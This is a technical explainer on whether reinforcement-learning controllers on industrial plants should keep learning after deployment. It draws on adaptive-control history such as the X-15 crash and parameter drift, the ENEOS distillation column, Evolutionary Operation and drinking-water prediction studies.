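# Cautious online fine-tuning of offline-trained controllers on live plants

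## Plant controllers, offline training and learning in operation

Online fine-tuning means further training a control policy on data from the plant it already controls. The policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps plant measurements to control actions. Engineers first train it offline, on stored operating records or in a simulator, and then deploy it on a plant such as a distillation column, waterworks, reactor or cooling system. After that, they can keep the policy fixed or let it continue learning from the plant's data.

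Controllers need further training after deployment mainly because plants change. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, ran a learned controller on the cooling plants of a university and a mixed-use commercial building. Chillers in such plants lose efficiency over months or years as scale and dirt build up on the heat exchangers, then recover at once when someone cleans the exchangers. Temperature sensor readings drift, then jump when the sensors are recalibrated. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, joint guidance from the American and Australian cyber security agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC), lists drifting process models among the significant risks of bringing AI into plants that supply essential services. A policy that is never updated will slowly stop fitting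 its plant, but each update puts the equipment under a slightly different controller that nobody has yet observed in operation.

### The layers of plant control

The lowest layer of a plant's control system consists of local feedback loops. Each loop holds one measurement, such as a flow, level or temperature, at a setpoint, the target value set by an operator or a higher-level controller. Most of these loops use PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controllers. A PID controller calculates its output from the current gap between measurement and setpoint, the gap accumulated over time, and how fast the gap is changing, then sends that output to a valve, pump or heater. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) calls these loops the regulatory layer and places the choice of setpoints in a layer above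 it.

The upper layer, supervisory control, adjusts the setpoints to save energy or make more product. This can be done by an operator, a set of hand-written rules, an optimiser with a model of the process, or a learned policy. The incumbent controller is whatever already does this job and has the trust of plant staff. In the cooling plants that Luo and colleagues studied, it was a rule-based program that decided which machines ran and at what setpoints.

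A learned policy can also replace a local loop. In *Reinforcement learning meets bioprocess control through behaviour cloning*, Gil, Del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025) let a policy directly set the flow of carbon dioxide into an outdoor algae pond, in place of a PID controller. This leaves the plant more exposed to the policy's mistakes than supervisory control does, because a local loop still makes fast corrections when a supervisory policy picks a poor setpoint.

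Alarms warn operators that the plant has left its normal operating limits and that they need to act soon. An alarm helps only if the operator responds correctly. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, estimates that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action about one time in ten, and one time in a hundred at best.

A trip detects that a variable has passed a threshold tied to the plant's safe operating limits and forces the equipment into a safe state, for instance by shutting off steam. An interlock blocks a control action that could start a hazard, whether the action comes from an operator or from the control system. HSE recommends that both be sufficiently independent of the control system, so that one fault cannot disable the controller and the protection together. Fine-tuning should therefore have no way to alter a trip. A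 bad policy can still increase risk despite this separation. HSE also notes that a failing control system can call on the protective system more often, and each extra call is another chance for the protection to fail.

### A distillation column as an example

A hypothetical distillation column separates a liquid mixture by boiling it with heat from steam. A local loop holds the steam flow at its setpoint, expressed as a percentage of its range, and a learned policy moves that setpoint every 5 minutes, or 288 times a day. A move has no visible effect for the first 10 minutes, a delay called the dead time. The column reaches its new steady state 2 hours after the move, which is its settling time. The policy makes another 24 decisions before the full effect of one is visible.

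A 1% increase in the steam setpoint eventually raises a critical temperature by 0.8 °C. That temperature normally has a constraint margin of 3 °C below its limit, so a sustained increase of 3.75% in the setpoint would use up the whole margin.

Running the column costs 100 units a day on average, with a day-to-day standard deviation of 5. A candidate update to the policy would save 2 units a day, or 730 a year, which is about a week's operating cost. That saving is worth having but hard to detect. If daily costs are independent and normally distributed, a day under the better policy will cost more than a day under the old one about 39% of the time.

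### States, actions, rewards and values

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that trains a policy from the consequences of its actions. The state is the information the policy receives when it chooses an action. For the column, this is the temperatures, flows and pressures, the current steam setpoint and, because of the dead time, the last few moves. The action is the new steam setpoint. The reward is a number that scores each 5-minute interval, here the negative of its operating cost. For the cooling plants, Luo and colleagues used 50 measurements as the state, 12 setpoints and on/off switches as the action, and the negative of the energy consumed in 5 minutes as the reward.

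The next 5 minutes are a poor guide when a move takes 2 hours to play out. Reinforcement learning therefore works with a value function, which estimates the total reward still to come. The action-value function of a policy π is

Q(s, a) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

the expected sum of rewards after taking action a in state s and following π from then on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. For the column the choice matters a good deal: with γ = 0.9 a reward 2 hours away counts for 8% of its face value, and with γ = 0.99 for 79%. Given an accurate Q, a better policy follows directly, since in each state one takes the action with the highest value.

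Constraints are limits that the plant must respect regardless of the reward. Some apply to actions, which software can check before sending them to the equipment. Others apply to later measurements, such as the column's temperature, so checking them in advance requires a prediction. Luo and colleagues had 59 constraints on actions and 24 on measurements. The standard mathematical treatment caps the expected total of violations. Bloor and colleagues object that this still allows individual violations, whereas process plants typically need their limits to hold at every time step, both during and after learning.

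### Offline training and its blind spot

Offline reinforcement learning trains the policy from a fixed set of records, each holding a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. In a common version, a neural network estimates Q, and training moves its estimate for each recorded state and action towards the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. After many passes through the records, the estimates also reflect the distant consequences of each action, and training has not tried any actions on the plant. In *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, from Imperial College London and Shell, Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025) prefer records to simulators because detailed dynamic simulators are expensive to build and slow to run, most processes lack one, and a policy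 trained in one performs worse wherever the real plant behaves differently.

The weakness is the max, which is taken over every possible action in the next state, including actions that nobody ever took there. The network's estimates for those actions can be too high or too low, and the max selects the ones that are too high. The inflated value then becomes part of the target for the preceding state, so the error spreads backwards. A policy learning online would try the overrated action, receive a poor reward and correct the estimate, but a policy learning from a fixed set of records can't do this. Suppose the column's records contain steam setpoints only between 48% and 52%, and the network assigns a high value to 60%. The records contain no evidence against that value, although going from 50% to 60% would add 8 °C against a margin of 3 °C. This mismatch between the recorded actions and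 those the new policy prefers is called distribution shift.

Plant records often cover only a narrow range of conditions and actions. Park, Shim and Lee observe in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Control of Complex Chemical Processes* that chemical plants typically operate within a narrow range of desired conditions. Rule-based controllers also repeat the same actions, and much of the historical data from the cooling plants showed no variation in actions. Luo and colleagues found that networks trained on this data often ignored the action and predicted energy use from the state alone. Their prediction error looked fine, but they were useless for choosing between setpoints. The lack of variation also makes it hard to evaluate a new policy from old records. The basic method reweights recorded outcomes by how likely the new policy was to take the same actions. Bloor and colleagues note that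 when the old controller was deterministic, as most industrial controllers are, the weights fall to zero wherever the two disagree.

Several methods limit the problem by keeping the policy close to the recorded actions. Behaviour cloning imitates those actions and ignores rewards. Conservative Q-learning lowers the estimated value of unrecorded actions, and implicit Q-learning never evaluates them. These methods all reduce the risk, but only data from the plant can establish whether an untried setpoint is better. Some methods adapt offline training to prepare for later fine-tuning on such data. One of them, *Cal-QL* (2023), had the best score after fine-tuning on 9 of 11 benchmark tasks. However, the tasks were simulated, and a simulation can be restarted after a failure.

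### One cycle of fine-tuning

The algae pond is an example of this cycle. Gil and colleagues trained their policy offline on four days of records from a PID controller. On the live pond, it set the carbon dioxide flow between 0 and 10 litres a minute every 10 seconds to hold the pH at 8. After each action, the system stored the measurements, action and reward in a replay buffer, a store of past data that supplies training examples. The buffer began full of historical data, which new experience gradually displaced. At 23:59 each day the policy trained for 50 epochs, compared with 4,000 in the offline stage, because too many updates can overfit it to recent data or destabilise it. The retrained policy took over the next morning. The controller works only in daylight, so it was idle during each replacement, whereas a controller on a column that runs around the clock has no idle period.

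The published algorithm returns to acting immediately after retraining and limits each update by capping the number of epochs. A more cautious cycle checks the retrained candidate before it acts. Luo and colleagues wrote unit tests for their value network that changed a chiller's temperature setpoint in the input by half a degree Fahrenheit and compared the predicted change in energy use with the change engineers expected. A plant can also run the candidate in shadow mode, where it receives live measurements but cannot act on them. If the candidate passes, it replaces the old policy, which the plant keeps in case it needs to switch back (rollback).

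The building management system in the cooling plants could modify an action for safety before passing it on. If the buffer then stores the requested action instead of the executed one, the policy learns to attribute the plant's response to the wrong action.

How often to retrain the policy is a separate choice from how often it acts. Learning at every step would give the column up to 288 different policies a day. A single settling period would then mix the effects of about two dozen of them, and engineers could not examine each one before it acted. Nightly retraining keeps the policy fixed for a day, so the day's cost can be attributed to one version. Luo and colleagues also retrained daily, on all the data collected up to that day. They gained only about 300 new samples each day, close to the column's 288. The column's samples provide less information than 288 independent ones would, because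 a day contains only 12 non-overlapping settling periods. Retraining only occasionally, after some weeks or after an event such as a heat-exchanger cleaning, gathers more evidence and leaves time for longer tests, but the plant runs an outdated policy in the meantime.

### Three views

Some engineers and researchers would keep the policy fixed in service because, they argue, test results apply only to the controller that was tested. Others favour frequent small updates, which let the policy adapt to a changing plant while staying close to a version that worked. Still others would accept an update only with a guarantee, usually statistical, that the new policy will perform no worse than the current controller.

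Much of the disagreement is about facts. It is unclear how much of the gain in live trials comes from continued learning and how much from a good initial policy. It is also unclear whether a small change to a network's parameters produces only a small change in the plant's behavior. A policy that never tries new actions will learn little, so someone has to decide which trials the constraint margin allows. Daily swings of 5 units can hide a saving of 2, and they could hide a loss of the same size for weeks. Views also differ on how much protection operators provide when they approve updates or override actions, and on whether a policy trained every night on data from ordinary days can still handle a rare upset.

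## The case for keeping the controller fixed

If a policy's parameters never change in service, engineers can test it once and the results will still describe it a year later. A 35-day trial of such a policy provides 35 days of evidence about the controller that will run the plant afterwards. If the policy is retrained every night, the same trial tests 35 different controllers for one day each, and the plant then runs on another that was not tested.

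A fixed policy still reads new measurements every few minutes and adjusts its actions, but the same measurements always lead to the same action, so operators can learn how it behaves. On the hypothetical distillation column, an operator would learn how far the policy usually cuts the steam when the temperature rises, and would notice a cut that was much too large. After a fault, engineers can run the logged measurements through the same version of the policy and reproduce its actions. If the policy learns in service, they first have to recover the parameters in use at the time and then work out which data produced them.

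Self-adjustment also makes stability harder to establish. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) point out in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* that disturbances don't affect whether a fixed linear control loop is stable. Once the controller adjusts its own parameters, stability depends on the setpoints and disturbances it encounters, so a loop that passed its tests can become unstable under different setpoints or disturbances. A neural network with fixed parameters has only part of the linear loop's advantage because it is nonlinear, but its engineers at least know which function they are testing.

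Engineers have built self-adjusting controllers since the 1950s, in a field called adaptive control. The field's failures are the main historical evidence for keeping a controller fixed.

### The X-15 crash

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew from dense air to the edge of space. Its control surfaces had a strong effect at low altitude and almost none at the highest altitudes. A controller multiplies an error by a gain to get its correction, and no single gain suited the whole flight. One of the three aircraft carried the MH-96, an adaptive system that kept the gain as high as was usable during flight by raising it until the control loop began to oscillate slightly, at the edge of instability, and lowering it when the oscillation exceeded a preset size.

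NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) reviewed 65 flights with the MH-96 adaptive controller. The aircraft responded almost uniformly across flight conditions, and the designers did not need accurate aerodynamic data in advance. But pilot commands and stray signals sometimes lowered the controller's gain at bad moments, and at other times the gain rose past the critical value and the aircraft's motions diverged.

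On 15 November 1967 this aircraft crashed, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the sequence in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. A minute after launch, arcing in an experiment's motor disturbed the electrical system for almost three minutes. The aircraft drifted off its heading, entered a spin and came out of it in an inverted dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 began a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation, which drove the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that.

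Engineers disagree about how much of the X-15 crash to blame on the adaptive gain. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the aircraft's MH-96 controller and cut one control surface's effectiveness by 80%. The MH-96 could not recover, but a modern adaptive controller could, and they conclude that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with modern controllers. Barshi and colleagues mainly blame the electrical fault, and think the flight could very likely have been saved if ground control had aborted it at the first clear signs of trouble. They list the gain design only as a contributing factor, yet they attribute the aircraft's destruction to loads from the MH-96's oscillation. The simulation is weak evidence about those last seconds because it did not reproduce the pilot's recovery from the spin.

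The accident is also relevant to the argument about operators. By 1967 the three aircraft had different instrument panels and slightly different emergency procedures. Jeb Orr, who worked on the later accident review, told NASA (2015) that the differences were fine on 99% of flights but led to confusion when things went wrong.

*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr et al., 2014) describes the X-15 crash as the only aerospace accident to kill crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. NASA later returned to adaptation, in a more limited form, for its Space Launch System rocket. The rocket has a fixed-gain controller, and an adaptive component raises its responsiveness when tracking errors grow too large and lowers it when unwanted oscillations appear. NASA tested this component on an F/A-18 jet over more than 100 trajectories.

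### Self-tuning regulators and parameter drift

In 1973 Karl Johan Åström and Björn Wittenmark published the self-tuning regulator, which became one of the main forms of adaptive control in the process industries. At every sample, the regulator compares the latest measurement with the prediction of a simple plant model and corrects the model's parameters by least squares. It then calculates the control action that would be best if those parameters were exactly right. Engineers don't have to model the plant separately, and the controller can adapt as the plant changes. By the end of the 1970s, theorists had proved several adaptive algorithms stable.

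The proofs assumed that the designer knew the basic structure of the plant's dynamics. In *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1982) objected that every real plant has fast dynamics that the model omits and disturbances that are not measured. They concluded that engineers could not confidently use any of the algorithms in the paper, including the self-tuning regulator.

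Their 1985 paper gives a simple example. The designer's model had one slow mode, and the simulated plant had two additional fast, well-damped ones. The setpoint was constant, and a small sine wave disturbed the output. For several hundred seconds the output seemed to have settled into a small, steady oscillation, but one controller parameter kept drifting until the loop became unstable.

The cause lies in the update rule, which changes each parameter k at a rate proportional to the product of a plant signal w and the error e. The disturbance appears in both:

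w = b + c sin ωt,  e = a sin(ωt + φ).

Their product averages ½ac cos φ, which is generally not zero, so k drifts by about that amount per unit of time and never settles. Halving the disturbance halves both a and c, which makes the drift four times slower but only delays the failure. Rohrs and colleagues found no constant-setpoint system that could counter the drift, and recommended adaptive control only where a known stable backup controller or another safeguard was available.

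### Bursting

Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, argues that practitioners had good reason to distrust adaptive control. One of the reasons he reviews is bursting, in which a controller works well for a long time, suddenly oscillates, and then recovers without any repair.

A hypothetical heated tank can illustrate the mechanism. Let y be its temperature in degrees above the surroundings. In each time step the tank keeps 80% of that excess and the heater adds u degrees, so the next temperature is 0.8y + u. An adaptive controller estimates the two coefficients, 0.8 and 1, as a and b. It then sets the heater so that the predicted next temperature equals the setpoint of 10:

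u = (10 − ay)/b.

During quiet operation, the estimates start out correct, at a = 0.8 and b = 1. The temperature stays at 10, and the heater adds 2 degrees per step to replace the lost heat.

The new data are now uninformative because every record contains the same two numbers, y = 10 and u = 2. Every pair of estimates for which 10a + 2b = 10 fits these records equally well. That includes the correct estimates (8 + 2 = 10), but also a = 0.92 and b = 0.4 (9.2 + 0.8 = 10).

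Noise and small disturbances push the parameter estimates along a line of values that fit the data almost equally well, so the data do little to correct the drift. Many self-tuning regulators also discount old records to follow a changing plant, and so lose the start-up data that would have constrained the estimates. The prediction errors stay small, so an engineer who monitors them does not see the drift.

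Online updates can make the temperature start oscillating suddenly. Suppose the estimates reach a = 0.92 and b = 0.4. The controller then changes the heater by 2.3 degrees for each degree of temperature error, when 0.8 would be right. If the temperature rises to 10.1, the heater drops from 2 to 1.77, and the next temperature is 9.85. The error has changed sign and grown by half. At this rate it exceeds 1 degree within six steps. The loop becomes unstable when a passes 0.9, and while the plant is quiet there is little warning that the estimates are approaching that point.

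The oscillation makes both the temperature and the heater output vary, so only estimates near a = 0.8 and b = 1 fit the new records. The estimates return to those values, the oscillation dies away, and the drift starts again.

Control engineers call data persistently exciting if every long enough stretch of it varies enough to determine all the parameters. With φ = (y, u), this means that for some window length and some α > 0, the sum of φφᵀ over every window of that length is at least αI, where I is the identity matrix. The quiet tank fails this test, because lowering a by 0.1 and raising b by 0.5 leaves every prediction unchanged. A controller that holds the plant steady makes the problem worse by removing the variation it needs to learn from.

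*Bursting scenaria in adaptive algorithms* constructs a bursting scenario for a wide class of estimation methods and uses it to derive a lower bound on their worst-case performance when excitation is insufficient. Bursts are short and the quiet periods between them are long, so average error can hide them, but a temperature limit applies to the peak temperature.

### Repairs to adaptive control

A dead zone stops the parameter updates whenever the prediction error is small enough for noise to explain it. If noise in the tank never exceeded 0.05 degrees, a dead zone of that width would freeze the estimates during quiet operation. But the designer has to know the noise bound in advance, and the controller can't learn a real plant change whose effect stays within that bound.

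Normalisation divides each update by a measure of signal size, such as 1 + y² + u². This keeps a large upset from changing the parameters too much in one step, but on its own it does not stop slow drift.

The most direct fix is to stop adapting when the data are uninformative. Åström proposed this in a commentary printed with the 1985 paper by Rohrs and colleagues. He accepted that the instability was real and traced it to the constant setpoint, which leaves a whole line of parameter values in equilibrium. To avoid fitting "a model to bad data", he advised monitoring the excitation and, when it is too low, either adding small test signals or switching the adaptation off. Rohrs and colleagues agreed that test signals could help, but only if they were strong enough at low frequencies to outweigh the disturbance, which on a working plant means deliberately moving the process.

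These repairs let theorists prove that signals and parameters stay bounded despite limited disturbances and modelling errors. This removed the worst failures, but a bound can still be far wider than a plant's constraint margin. According to *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, an MIT thesis, finding practically meaningful stability margins for adaptive systems remained an open problem long after the field's foundations were laid in the early 1980s. The thesis offers a solution for one class of linear plants.

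The history applies only partly to online fine-tuning of neural networks. The MH-96 adjusted its gain in flight and self-tuning regulators update at every sample, so adaptation and plant dynamics can interact within a single upset. A policy that retrains at night and stays fixed all day avoids that fast interaction, but it can still drift from one night to the next because it learns from the same kind of uninformative data. The cooling-plant networks that ignored the action when predicting energy use had learned from records with the same defect as the tank's. A replay buffer postpones the problem by keeping older and more varied records until records from quiet days displace them.

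### The ENEOS butadiene column

ENEOS Materials has used a learned policy on a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, since 2022. The column purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, the policy took over from operators who had been adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level stable while recovering as much waste heat as possible.

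ENEOS chose this column because conventional control had not solved the problem, and kept PID loops and model-based controllers where they worked. That fits the view in *A practitioner’s assessment of Deep Reinforcement Learning for industrial process control applications* (2023) that reinforcement learning with neural networks is unlikely to replace either type of controller.

The automation company Yokogawa supplied the policy and trained it in a simulator based on plant data. Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* reports about 30 training trials, followed by checks against historical and live data. When engineers could not explain the policy's behaviour or saw no clear energy benefit, they sent it back for more training. For the next six months, the policy only recommended valve settings. Operators reviewed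 them and manually entered the ones they accepted.

The policy then controlled the column directly for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022, without a manual takeover or any off-specification product. The target had been 30 days, and scheduled maintenance ended the run. Yokogawa (2022) presented the result as confirmation that reinforcement learning can be safe in a real plant. Rule-based limits constrained the policy throughout, the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch back to conventional control.

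Over the following year, the column went through seasonal temperature changes of about 40 °C and daily changes in feed composition. Control Global reports that the column used about 40% less steam than under manual control. Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS had formally adopted the system. By 2026 the system had been in routine use for more than four years, through regular shutdowns, without problems caused by the model.

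Yokogawa's publications are inconsistent about whether the policy kept learning. Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues (2025), in *Smart control, real impact*, describe the algorithm as "constantly learning", but also report that the policy resumed work after a shutdown without retraining and kept control without re-tuning. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* says the model was modified, apparently before the year-long run, based on its behaviour in operation and on data analyses from ENEOS. The learning trials Yokogawa describes took place in the simulator. Most likely, engineers revised the policy offline at least once and otherwise left it fixed, though they may have revised it again during later shutdowns.

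All this evidence comes from interested parties. Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage, one of its vice presidents wrote the Chemical Processing article, and Donepudi and colleagues work for Yokogawa or its subsidiary KBC. The 40% saving is relative to manual valve adjustment, so a conventional automatic controller might have achieved part of it. Nobody compared the fixed policy with one that kept learning. The four years of routine use are more persuasive, because a manufacturer has little reason to keep a controller that spoils its product.

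### How a fixed policy ages

Feedback lets a fixed policy compensate for some changes in the plant, as it evidently did at ENEOS, but slow losses can build up unnoticed. Suppose fouling on the hypothetical column raises the daily operating cost under the fixed policy by 0.02 units each day. After 100 days the policy wastes 2 units a day, which is still hard to detect. Over a year the waste totals about 1,330 units, or 13 days' operating cost.

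The usual remedy is to retrain the policy offline on newer records and install the result. This still changes a live controller, and the change is likely to be larger the longer the interval between retrainings. Each version needs its own tests and whatever approval the plant requires for control changes. If ENEOS had operators enter each version's recommendations for six months, as it did before, and tested one version at a time, it could install at most two a year.

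The tank's lack of excitation also limits offline retraining, because data from a fixed deterministic policy contain no alternatives to its usual actions. Anderson describes a related problem in adaptive control, where a model identified under one controller is valid only for a restricted range of controllers, and a new controller designed from it may make the plant unstable. As the plant drifts further, a useful new policy may have to differ more from the one that produced its training data.

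## The case for frequent small updates

A controller's test results apply to the plant as it was during the test, but the plant keeps changing even if the controller does not. Supporters of frequent updates would therefore correct the policy in many small steps instead of replacing it once or twice a year. They also argue that some of the data needed to improve the policy can come only from live operation.

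### How plants drift

Other parts of a plant also drift, as the heat exchangers and sensors did in the cooling plants. Filter membranes clog over weeks or months. Catalysts lose activity as carbon covers them or impurities poison them. Operators usually compensate by running the reactor hotter, which leaves less margin before it reaches its constraints. A new batch of feed can change a plant's behavior within minutes.

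*GVFs in the Real World* (Janjua, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes a drinking-water plant that draws from a river. In winter, clean water reaches the intake from under the ice. The spring thaw raises the flow, turbidity and organic matter, and mountain snowmelt and heavy rain bring further surges in early summer. The plant has no sensors for many of the causes of changing conditions, such as farmers upstream changing their practices or a fire in the town suddenly raising demand.

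How often a policy needs updating depends on how fast these changes happen. Fouling on the hypothetical column wastes about 1,330 units a year under a fixed policy. If each update fully corrected the policy, monthly updates would cut the waste to about 110 units a year and nightly updates to about 4. Most of the gain comes from moving from yearly to monthly updates. Nightly or more frequent updates help mainly where conditions shift within days, as in a river during a thaw.

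### What old records leave out

Records from a deterministic controller can vary far more than the heated tank's and still not show what its actions do. For example, a water plant's controller might always set the chemical dose d to twice the incoming turbidity T. If the turbidity after treatment is aT − bd, where b is the turbidity removed per unit of dose, every record shows an outgoing turbidity of (a − 2b)T. The records therefore determine a − 2b, but not a or b separately. If a − 2b is 0.1, b might be 0.2 (with a = 0.5) or 0.4 (with a = 0.9). A few weeks of occasional small departures from the rule could show which is correct, but more records under the same rule would not, even after another ten years.

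Engineers could try other doses in a laboratory or a simulator, but the results may not carry over to the live plant. Rutten (2015), in *Methods For Online Sequential Process Improvement*, notes that the best settings often differ between a pilot plant and the full-scale one because the equipment and surroundings differ. The statistician George Box encountered this problem in the chemical industry in the 1950s and responded by experimenting on the production plant itself.

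### Evolutionary Operation

*Evolutionary Operation* (Box, 1957) proposed that plants should produce information about how to improve the product along with the product. During normal production, the plant's own staff run it at a few settings in turn, all close enough to the current best ones that the product stays within specification. They repeat this cycle until an effect stands out from the noise. A committee of plant staff, managers and a statistician then decides whether to move to better settings, try wider changes, switch to other variables or stop.

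On the hypothetical column, staff could vary the steam setpoint, currently 50%, and the reflux setpoint, currently 40%, which controls how much condensed product flows back into the top of the column. They change steam by half a percentage point and reflux by one point in each direction. If a one-point change in reflux moves the critical temperature by 0.3 °C, the worst combination uses 0.7 °C of the 3 °C margin. Each setting runs for a day, and staff discard the data from the first two hours, while the column settles.

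| Steam | Reflux | Daily cost, first cycle | Average daily cost, 25 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 101 | 100.2 |
| 49.5% | 39% | 96 | 98.9 |
| 50.5% | 39% | 104 | 101.3 |
| 49.5% | 41% | 103 | 99.3 |
| 50.5% | 41% | 99 | 101.3 |

The steam effect is the average cost of the two high-steam settings minus that of the two low-steam settings. In the first cycle it is 101.5 − 99.5 = 2 units. The daily standard deviation is 5, so the standard error of the effect after n cycles is 5/√n. After one cycle that is 5, too large to distinguish a 2-unit effect from noise. After 25 cycles the effect is 101.3 − 99.1 = 2.2 units with a standard error of 1. Noise alone would produce an effect that large about 3% of the time. The reflux effect is only 0.2, well within the noise. The committee moves the steam setpoint to 49.5%, leaves reflux alone and saves about 1.1 units a day, or 400 a year.

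The experiment added almost no cost, because the savings on one side offset the losses on the other and the four outer settings averaged 100.2 units, the same as the centre. The savings and losses cancel as long as cost changes roughly linearly over such small steps. Near the optimum, every departure raises cost slightly. Slow fouling barely affects the comparison, since each setting recurs every five days and fouling raises all five averages almost equally.

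The drawback is that this decision took 125 days. Over that time, fouling at 0.02 units a day would have added 2.5 units to the daily cost, more than the move saved. Doubling the steps would give the same confidence in about a month, but would use 1.4 °C of the margin. Another option is to act on weaker evidence. In simulations, Rutten found that this suits plants whose best settings keep changing, because waiting for certainty leaves the actual settings out of date.

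Rutten's review includes some large industrial gains. A manufacturer raised its enzyme yield by 45% after varying the pH, temperature and nutrient dose of a fermentation. An automated version of the method adjusted the speed of a stone crusher as its parts wore and its feed varied. This improved performance by 5% to 20% over a fixed speed, although the system could not follow short-term changes in the raw material. However, published successes are a selective sample, and the method never became common. In a 1974 survey, companies that did not use it most often said they were reluctant to disturb a working process. Supervisors who agreed to use it often wanted changes so small that the method needed an impractical number of cycles.

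Evolutionary Operation is more direct evidence for small experiments on live plants than for nightly retraining of a neural network. Box's committee moves one or two known setpoints after comparing the old and new settings over the same weeks. A training run changes thousands of parameters at once and can alter the policy's response in many states, and usually nobody alternates between the old and new versions before adopting the new one.

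### A world bigger than the controller

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) make a more general argument for continued learning in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. They start from the idea that the world is always larger than the agent acting in it, where an agent is anything that learns and acts, such as a plant controller. Because the agent may lack the capacity to store one solution that is best in every situation, it should keep adjusting an approximate solution to fit its recent experience, which they call tracking. Earlier experiments limited the agent's size by hand. Lewandowski and colleagues instead treat the agent as part of the environment, computed by the environment's own dynamics, so the environment necessarily has more capacity than any agent inside it, even one running on a bigger computer.

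Tracking can help even when the plant's physics never changes, because the effects of an unmeasured cause appear as drift in the controller's data. At a pet-food factory in Rutten's review, two oven temperatures were enough to control pellet moisture for 18 hours, but then the readings became unstable. Staff identified humidity from a rainstorm as the likely cause and switched to two other variables.

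However, a learning controller is not necessarily better than a fixed one just because no controller is perfect. Suppose the hypothetical column receives two kinds of feed in turn, and no instrument can tell them apart. One runs best at 48% steam and the other at 52%, and a setpoint x points away from the best costs an extra 0.5x² units a day. The best fixed policy stays at 50%, which costs an extra 2 units a day. A learning policy starts each feed at the setpoint for the other, 4 points off, and costs an extra 8 units a day until it has enough data to switch. It costs less overall than the fixed policy only if it switches within the first quarter of the time that each feed lasts. If the feed changes every few days, the fixed policy costs less. An instrument that identified the feed would let a fixed policy use the best setpoint for each, which would cost less than either.

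### Predictors at a drinking-water plant

The drinking-water study by Janjua and colleagues compares frozen and continually updated neural networks on real plant data. The plant adds chemicals that make dissolved solids clump together, then pulls the water through a membrane filter. It records 480 sensor values every second, but only 185 of them varied enough to use.

Each network predicted the future of one sensor. Its target was a discounted sum of the sensor's coming readings, which is a value function with a sensor reading in place of the reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, the sum mainly covers the next 100 readings. After each new reading c, the network adjusts its weights w by

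w ← w + α[c + γf(s′) − f(s)]∇f(s),

where f(s) is its previous prediction, f(s′) is its new one and α is the step size. The bracket is the gap between the old prediction and a better-informed one, and the gradient ∇f(s) shows how to change each weight to narrow it. Many learned controllers update their value estimates in much the same way.

In the first experiments, the researchers trained networks on four days of data and tested them on the fifth. A network trained only offline predicted well, since little changes at a plant in a day. The researchers then trained on 1–23 November 2022, used 24–30 November to choose the online step size, and tested on 1–7 December. For this test they kept one reading every 10 seconds, so the networks had to predict about 1,000 seconds ahead.

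The sensors in the longer test measured the temperature of the incoming water and the pressure on the filter membrane. Both the frozen and the learning networks started far from the correct values. The learning network moved close to them and stayed there for the rest of the week, while the frozen one did not adjust. Janjua and colleagues show the difference in plots but give no error figures for it.

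This is good evidence that a predictor can go out of date within weeks and that simple online updates can fix it. It does not show how often to update, because the frozen network's training data ended a week before the test and the researchers did not test a network retrained nightly. They argue, however, that daily retraining, which was enough for the cooling plants, may be too slow for water, where sensor readings can shift considerably within a day.

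The study covers prediction but not control. The researchers replayed stored data in order, which is a fair test of a predictor because its predictions do not affect the plant, whereas a controller's actions would have changed the later readings. Better prediction also does not imply better control. The plant cannot change the river's temperature, for example, so a network can track it perfectly without learning the effect of any action. Janjua and colleagues describe the work as a feasibility study and name control, such as of chemical dosing or filter washing, as the next step.

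### Offline training as a starting point

In *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ni, Jain and colleagues argue that offline training should be different if the policy will keep learning later. Offline methods usually treat untried actions pessimistically, which makes sense if the policy will never learn again. They argue that a policy trained to avoid such actions may never try them on the plant, and so never discover which of them are good. They want offline training to produce a policy that remembers what has happened since deployment, sometimes tries promising actions, and tries something else when one fails.

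A trial can be worthwhile even when the action looks bad on average. Suppose an untried steam setting on a column is equally likely to save 2 units a day or lose 3. A policy that must decide once, from the records, rejects it because the expected loss is 0.5 units a day. A 50-day trial loses 25 units on average, but half the time it reveals a saving of 2 units a day for the remaining 315 days of the year. Averaged over both outcomes, that later saving is worth 315 units, so the trial has an expected net gain of 290. This reasoning holds only if the worst outcome is a modest loss. If the setting could break the temperature limit, the expected gain would not justify the trial.

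Ni and colleagues accept that some pessimism may still be necessary. As soon as training stops penalising untried actions, their value estimates become inflated again, and preventing this without returning to pessimism remains an open problem. Experiments on adaptability have so far mostly used very simple decision problems or modified benchmark tasks.

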